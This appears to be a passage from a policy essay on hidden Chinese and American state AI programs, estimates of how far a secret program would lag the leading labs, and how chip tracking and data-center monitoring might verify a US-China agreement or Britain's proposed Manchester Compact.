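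American officials have said nearly the opposite. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said procurement records for the PLA and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese military against American targets, which Alibaba denied. The Commerce Department had blacklisted Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernization.

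The procurement records are weaker evidence than they sound. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open weights, and the companies that win the contracts are mostly integrators such as Shanxi 100 Trust, a private firm that sells computers with Huawei chips. A record that names DeepSeek shows that a unit wants the model, but not that DeepSeek's staff helped or even knew. The officials may have better evidence in classified files, but they haven't published it.

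The essay overstates its case too. iFlytek, which makes speech and language models, has long worked with China's security services. A company called iFlytek Digital won 20 of the PLA contracts in the CSET data, more than any other firm that doesn't report state ownership. iFlytek sold its shares in that company in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives. The essay gives no source for its "no evidence" claim, and a lab that did secret work for the PLA would be unlikely to disclose it. According to the public record, the military uses or wants some of the models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but nobody outside government has shown that these companies' engineers work on military projects.

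### Could China have a hidden state project?

China would find it easier than the United States to hide a classified frontier AI program. Taiwanese and American suppliers keep no records of chips that Huawei makes in China, and the state controls the power companies and the press. China has also kept quiet about large computers before. By 2021 it had two supercomputers in the world's fastest class but entered neither in the TOP500 list, so foreign specialists inferred their existence from scientific papers and talks.

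A project would no longer need American chips either. In June 2026 Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese hardware. The model was soon among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, though popularity there depends on price as well as ability.

The main obstacle for Chinese labs is a shortage of computing power. Anthropic's *2028* cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, so its choice of figures deserves some suspicion, but executives at those labs also complain about the shortage.

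China had 15 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025, according to data from Pilz and colleagues. If it had the same share of the roughly 12 million H100 equivalents in the world at the end of that year, its total was about 1.8 million, almost the same as OpenAI's 1.7 million. By this rough estimate, a secret state project would have needed every AI chip in China to start 2026 level with one American lab. That would have left Chinese companies with nothing to train on, but they kept releasing better models throughout 2025.

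Where researchers work also suggests that China's most capable AI is in commercial labs. The people who have trained large Chinese models work at companies, and dozens of firms compete for them. If a few hundred left for a secret site, the labs they left would be weaker.

A hidden project also fits poorly with Beijing's stated priorities. Under its "AI Plus" policy, the government aims to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, and Gul describes China as more concerned with practical uses than with building artificial general intelligence. Official priorities are only modest evidence, because a government can promote chatbots in public and pursue superintelligence in secret. But the two efforts would compete for chips, since a chip can't serve a hospital and train a model at the same time.

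A secret Chinese program ahead of the American labs is therefore even less likely than a secret American one. It is quite plausible that China has a smaller secret program that is somewhat behind DeepSeek and Moonshot and tuned for code-breaking or finding submarines.

### When would Beijing take over?

The Cairo Review's essay gives five conditions under which Beijing might take tighter control of a lab. A lab could become indispensable and then resist official guidance, especially on military or security work. A model could help cause a serious cyberattack, a biological incident or unrest. War or a crisis over Taiwan could break out, or sanctions could threaten China's access to computing. The Americans could cross a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Or labs could come to rely on foreign data centers or investors that Beijing found unacceptable.

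Even then, the essay predicts that the government would try stricter licensing, mandatory access for officials, partnerships with state laboratories and control over chips before seizing a firm. It predicts formal nationalization only if a firm is both central and unmanageable.

Washington's new rule on overseas data centers affects two of these conditions in opposite ways. It reduces the labs' dependence on foreign computing but also makes computing scarcer, which gives officials a reason to decide who gets the chips. Such rationing is probably the most likely route to a Chinese state project. It could begin as ordinary industrial policy, with two or three favored labs getting most of the supply.

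### How each side reads the other

Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a private company's values limit the military once AI matters enough. Reports of Anthropic engineers at the NSA and a former NSA director's seat on OpenAI's board strengthened that view. The ban on Fable 5 probably seemed like further evidence. American officials saw a dispute about safeguards, but observers in Beijing could easily see a lab that already took orders from the security services.

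American analysts similarly infer from registration, state data centers and PLA tenders for DeepSeek that Beijing has effectively nationalized China's labs. Anthropic's *2028* describes Chinese labs as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party.

Both readings have some basis, since both governments want military uses of AI and have gained power over their labs. But it is a mistake to treat every form of state control as preparation for war. China's screening of chatbots for banned political topics has little to do with the PLA, and an American review of models' hacking ability would make sense even if China had no AI.

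Lab executives have made this worse, according to the Cairo Review's essay. They compare AI to nuclear weapons to argue for caution, but people in Beijing who think the labs and the US government work together may hear a statement of American intentions. Anthropic has also proposed a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which it says would make safety talks with China more productive. A Chinese official could just as reasonably conclude that the talks are meant to keep China behind.

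The misreadings can also bring about what each side fears. If Beijing believes that American labs are part of a weapons program, it has a reason to draw its own labs closer to the PLA, which would give American analysts better evidence for what they already believed. The essay suggests narrow talks on dangerous capabilities, theft of model weights and incident reporting, but predicts that they would help more with managing a crisis than with limiting the competition.

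## How much do undeclared military programs weaken an AI agreement?

If the United States and China agreed to report their most capable AI work to each other, both would probably leave out some of their military and intelligence work. Some AI laws already make this exception, including the European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

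An agreement is a long way off, but people have begun to discuss one. According to the Cairo Review's essay, a US-China dialogue on governing frontier models was under consideration at the May 2026 summit in Beijing, mainly because of Mythos. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has since suggested international coordination modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, possibly including China. The harm from leaving out military work would depend mostly on who trains the best models.

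### What each arrangement would leave out

If private labs build the most capable systems and militaries buy access like any other customer, company reports would cover those systems. A military that used ChatGPT without declaring it would not conceal anything about the most capable AI. Each government could pass on its labs' figures for chips, training runs and safety tests, and other countries could check some of those figures by testing the released models. The agreement would also have to cover internal models, since labs use them for months before release.

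When deployment is classified, a declaration would still cover training but would miss military versions and uses. For example, it could include the training run behind Claude Gov, but it probably wouldn't include the special rules on what Claude Gov may do or the targets that Claude helped officers choose.

Some chips would also be missing. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) describes the funding for American spy agencies as a secret package. At the price per chip of Amazon's New Carlisle site, $9 billion would buy the equivalent of about 190,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The agencies seem to want the chips to run models they have bought, but a foreign inspector who never saw the machines couldn't rule out that they were being used for training.

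If a state secretly controlled its AI labs, its declaration could be wrong about the labs themselves. Officials could tell a lab to leave out a model or a finding, and the lab's report would still look complete. The US government already reviews models under unpublished rules, and two labs withheld their code-breaking discoveries after consulting it. According to the Cairo Review's essay, "classified development streams" would come before any outright nationalization. A lab's public models would then be a poor guide to its best ones. Secret control would weaken an agreement more than an open military exemption of the same size, because other states wouldn't know that anything was missing.

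If a country's most capable AI is in an undeclared state-run project, inspectors could visit every commercial data center in the country and learn only about less capable systems.

As far as outsiders can tell, the United States in late 2026 is somewhere between classified deployment and secret control. A declaration made now would therefore probably include the best American models but omit much about how agencies use them.

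### How far behind would a small secret program be?

AI developers improve their models by using more computing and by using it more efficiently, through better methods and training data. Effective compute combines the two. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing, its effective compute is ten times the computing it actually uses.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that software improves about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Computing for frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of about fiftyfold a year.

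Suppose a secret program has one hundredth of the leading lab's computing and equally good methods. If hardware and software gains together multiply the leader's effective computing by 50 each year, the secret program is about 14 months behind (log 100 ÷ log 50 = 1.18 years). The lag would be two years if software improved only twofold a year, and ten months if it improved fiftyfold.

One hundredth of the leading lab's computing is toward the low end of what a determined state might divert. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has proposed a US-China agreement called Plan A. The group estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing if it began a year before the deal, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's total at the end of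 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The diverted chips would be roughly 1 to 11 percent of the leading lab's computing, which gives a lag of 7 to 15 months.

A secret program would also have no customers to serve, so it could use all its computing for research. OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve customers in 2025, so a program with a hundredth of OpenAI's total computing would have a fiftieth of OpenAI's research computing and would be 12 months behind.

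The assumption of equally good methods matters a lot. If the program's methods were a year out of date, the gap would be 1,000-fold instead of 100-fold, and the lag would be 21 months. Learning the leader's methods from published papers, new recruits or spies would therefore save the program about seven months.

Training on another model's answers could save more. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of the model it was trained to imitate, with about 3 percent of the original training compute. A saving that large would cut a 100-fold gap to threefold and the lag to under four months, plus however long the developer had held the model before releasing it. The saving would probably be smaller for a frontier model, especially now that OpenAI and Anthropic are making their models harder to copy.

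Stealing the leader's weights would reduce the program's lag to zero on the day of the theft. The leader would then train better models, but for the next 14 months the stolen model would be better than anything the program could train itself. A program that stole the leader's weights once a year would never be more than a year behind, regardless of its own computing power.

These estimates assume that ability depends only on effective compute, that the secret program's computing power grows as fast as the leader's, and that new methods work equally well at every scale. The last assumption is doubtful. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A program with few chips would gain less from the leader's methods than the leader does, so its true lag is probably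 longer than estimated.

### What happens if a treaty freezes the labs?

While the leading labs keep improving, the secret program stays 14 months behind. If a treaty stops the labs from training better models, the program can catch up. How long that takes depends on what else the treaty stops.

| What the secret program can still do | Growth in its effective compute | Time to match the frozen models |
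|---|---|---|
| Add chips and improve its methods at the old pace | 50-fold a year | 14 months |
| Improve its methods at the old pace, with the same chips | 10-fold a year | 2 years |
| Improve its methods slowly, with the same chips | 2-fold a year | 6.6 years |

A treaty that tracked new chips well would rule out the first case. Ruling out the third would also require limits on AI research, including research that anyone can publish. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the program might catch up faster than in the second case. It estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, the program would catch up in 13 to 20 months without adding chips. But those rates come from years when many researchers worked openly on the problem, and a freeze would leave the secret program with less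 to copy.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in more detail. In the model, the country behind initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that leak from the leader. That share shrinks as it catches up, so a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that waits a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. The longer the pause has lasted when the cheating starts, the less time the leader has to notice and restart its own work, although the two countries' best models haven't changed.

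Gan then calculates how long both governments would find it worth paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the main example, this is about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, and a commitment to equal amounts of verified safety research extends it to 25 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement couldn't begin at the original monitoring cost.

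Gan chose the governments' gains and losses for illustration, so the exact months mean little, but the conclusion that a pause gets harder to police as chips accumulate is more reliable. In Gan's example, a 32 percent yearly chance of detection is enough to deter cheating at the start, but by month 18 it takes about 48 percent. The earlier illustration gave a 34 percent chance of detecting a small hidden site. The cheating in Gan's example involves an entire national program, which would be much harder to hide.

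A lead gained by cheating during a pause can also disappear once the pause ends. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause passes the leader. The leader then restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, because its own research is much faster. Cheating then helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, as a lead in hacking might be.

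### Agreements to disclose and agreements to stop

If an agreement only requires disclosure, the companies' lead is reassuring, because they keep improving their models, a small secret program stays behind them, and the declarations cover the most capable models. If the agreement caps the capabilities of declared labs, the same program becomes more dangerous, because the level it has to reach stops rising.

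If an agreement sets a low cap on training runs, a small hidden program could match the largest new run it allows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. An H100 chip does about 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so 290 of them, costing about $9 million, could reach that limit in 100 days. The program would need more chips to beat existing models, which the agreement lets people keep using, but better methods would keep lowering that number.

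For this reason, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute don't rely on declarations. Under their proposal, intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the limit on training. The proposal also restricts research, which would slow the progress a secret program could make with a fixed number of chips. These measures make the proposal much stronger than a cap that binds only declared labs, but it depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips.

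A cap also gives governments a reason to start secret programs. An agency that wants the best AI can now buy it from a company for a small fraction of what it cost to make. If companies had to stop training better models, the agency could get one only by training it in secret, and officials would worry that their rivals were already doing so. The cap would also leave researchers without their usual work. A military exemption would weaken the agreement further, because a lab could move a banned training run into a defense contract.

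Something similar happened with biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then greatly expanded its secret program behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. The convention had no inspections. The Soviet program had begun decades earlier, but the convention made a secret arsenal more valuable because it committed the United States, which had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, not to rebuild them.

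Plan A tries to avoid this trap during the years before its full pause. According to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, methods leak to secret projects but chips don't. The plan therefore limits new methods and lets the declared labs grow mainly by adding chips. Because those labs keep advancing, a hidden project with few chips should fall further behind. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, objects that this piles up "dry tinder", meaning a huge stock of chips that a country could quickly turn to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. The plan seems to reduce the danger from small hidden programs but increase the danger from a government that openly leaves the agreement.

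### Military uses and small programs

An agreement about how armies use AI would have a gap under any of the four arrangements, because the same model can sort invoices or pick targets, and counting chips won't show which it is doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think five years of serious work could make rules about computing in data centers verifiable. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then, because the devices move around and armies won't let rivals take them apart.

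Undeclared military programs are a good reason to doubt that disclosure by the labs would settle the military question. They are a much weaker objection to an agreement on training dangerous models, because such an agreement can work without anyone knowing what a drone's software does. Nuclear inspectors likewise check what happens to uranium without learning an air force's war plans.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes limiting computing only for military AI, with several countries checking compliance instead of each country checking itself. It hypothesizes that computing is more closely related to risk in military systems than in general ones. That seems doubtful, because some dangerous military models are small enough to run on a drone, and an army that adapts a commercial model gets most of the model's ability from training that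 someone else has already done.

A small program can also matter without having the most capable AI. Five thousand H100s could be enough to gain a secret advantage in code-breaking, which would worry a rival much more than a better chatbot would. Such a program could defeat an agreement meant to limit cyber weapons. It is a much smaller problem for an agreement meant to prevent a race to superintelligence, at least until its computing power or stolen models bring it near the frontier. Under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, 5,000 H100s would be clearly illegal because they could exceed the training cap in about six days, but someone would still have to find them.

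### Checking military data centers

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that under nuclear treaties, states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material, and inspectors then measure it and keep the facilities under surveillance. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, including the United States and China. An AI agreement couldn't copy that exemption, because it would have to bind those two countries above all.

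Recent proposals for AI depend more on counting chips than on trusting declarations. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large, declarable data centers and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. *How to Catch a GPU* is more cautious, estimating that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for and that inspectors couldn't fully rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Such a site would have about 6 percent of the computing OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and would be around nine months behind.

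Known military data centers pose a different problem, because the host state doesn't want foreigners inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes banning AI data centers from sensitive military sites and rates this as highly feasible within one or two years. A ban may be technically feasible, but American policy is moving in the opposite direction. The June 2026 memorandum directed officials to plan high-security facilities for large AI systems.

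Harack and colleagues assume that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it anyway. They propose installing simple monitoring devices in data centers and building a separate data center that both sides have checked, where software could examine the records without revealing secrets to either side.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how this might work. Devices on the data center's cables would turn all traffic into hashes, short codes that identify the data without revealing it. The foreign government would receive only the codes. It could later pick some at random, and the owner would have to feed the matching data into a sealed computer, which would report only whether the work had followed the rules. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the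 first step, using devices that monitor the link between a whole cluster and the outside world.

The design doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips, and inspectors need only one of their random checks to catch a violation. The overview says this kind of strong verification may be necessary for agreements without a military exemption. But somebody would have to watch the building continuously and record who entered and which machines they touched. A foreign government's sensors would also have to stay inside to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds. Generals might accept that at a logistics center, but it is hard to imagine the NSA accepting it at a site where it breaks codes.

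A mismatch between the codes and the data could also be an innocent fault. If governments excused every fault, cheats could pass off violations as faults, but the agreement would soon collapse if every fault were treated as a violation. The overview calls for long testing beforehand and an agreed procedure for investigating alarms.

None of these devices would help with a site that nobody had declared or found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on research and treats secret projects as a separate group. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that unexplained military or scientific successes might reveal a hidden program, though that evidence would appear only after the program had produced results.

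### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international AI agreement called the Manchester Compact, which he wants countries to agree on during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

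The announcement doesn't mention military or intelligence work. Its rules on openness and outside checks apply to "developers", a word that could include a government lab but normally suggests a company. It is also unclear whether a lab would have to report a model it had adapted for an army.

Britain has its own reasons to be vague about its military AI programs. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that the new government has made military AI an even higher priority. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, criticizes the secrecy around that work and its reliance on private contractors. Because Britain's armed forces mostly buy their AI, rules for developers could still cover many of the models they use, but not how they use them.

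For now, undeclared military programs would do the compact fairly little damage, because companies train the best models and two of the compact's guardrails are mainly about disclosure. Secret state control of those companies is the bigger threat, since the US government could restrict what American labs tell the compact's independent experts. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the compact needs both the United States and China to take part.

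The guardrail on human control could become more like a cap. Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. If the compact led countries to forbid work on self-improving AI, labs that obeyed would stop at the point where a secret program had the most to gain by continuing. An exemption for military work would then be a serious weakness.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If their definition of a developer includes government laboratories and companies working under classified contracts, the compact will at least formally cover military work.
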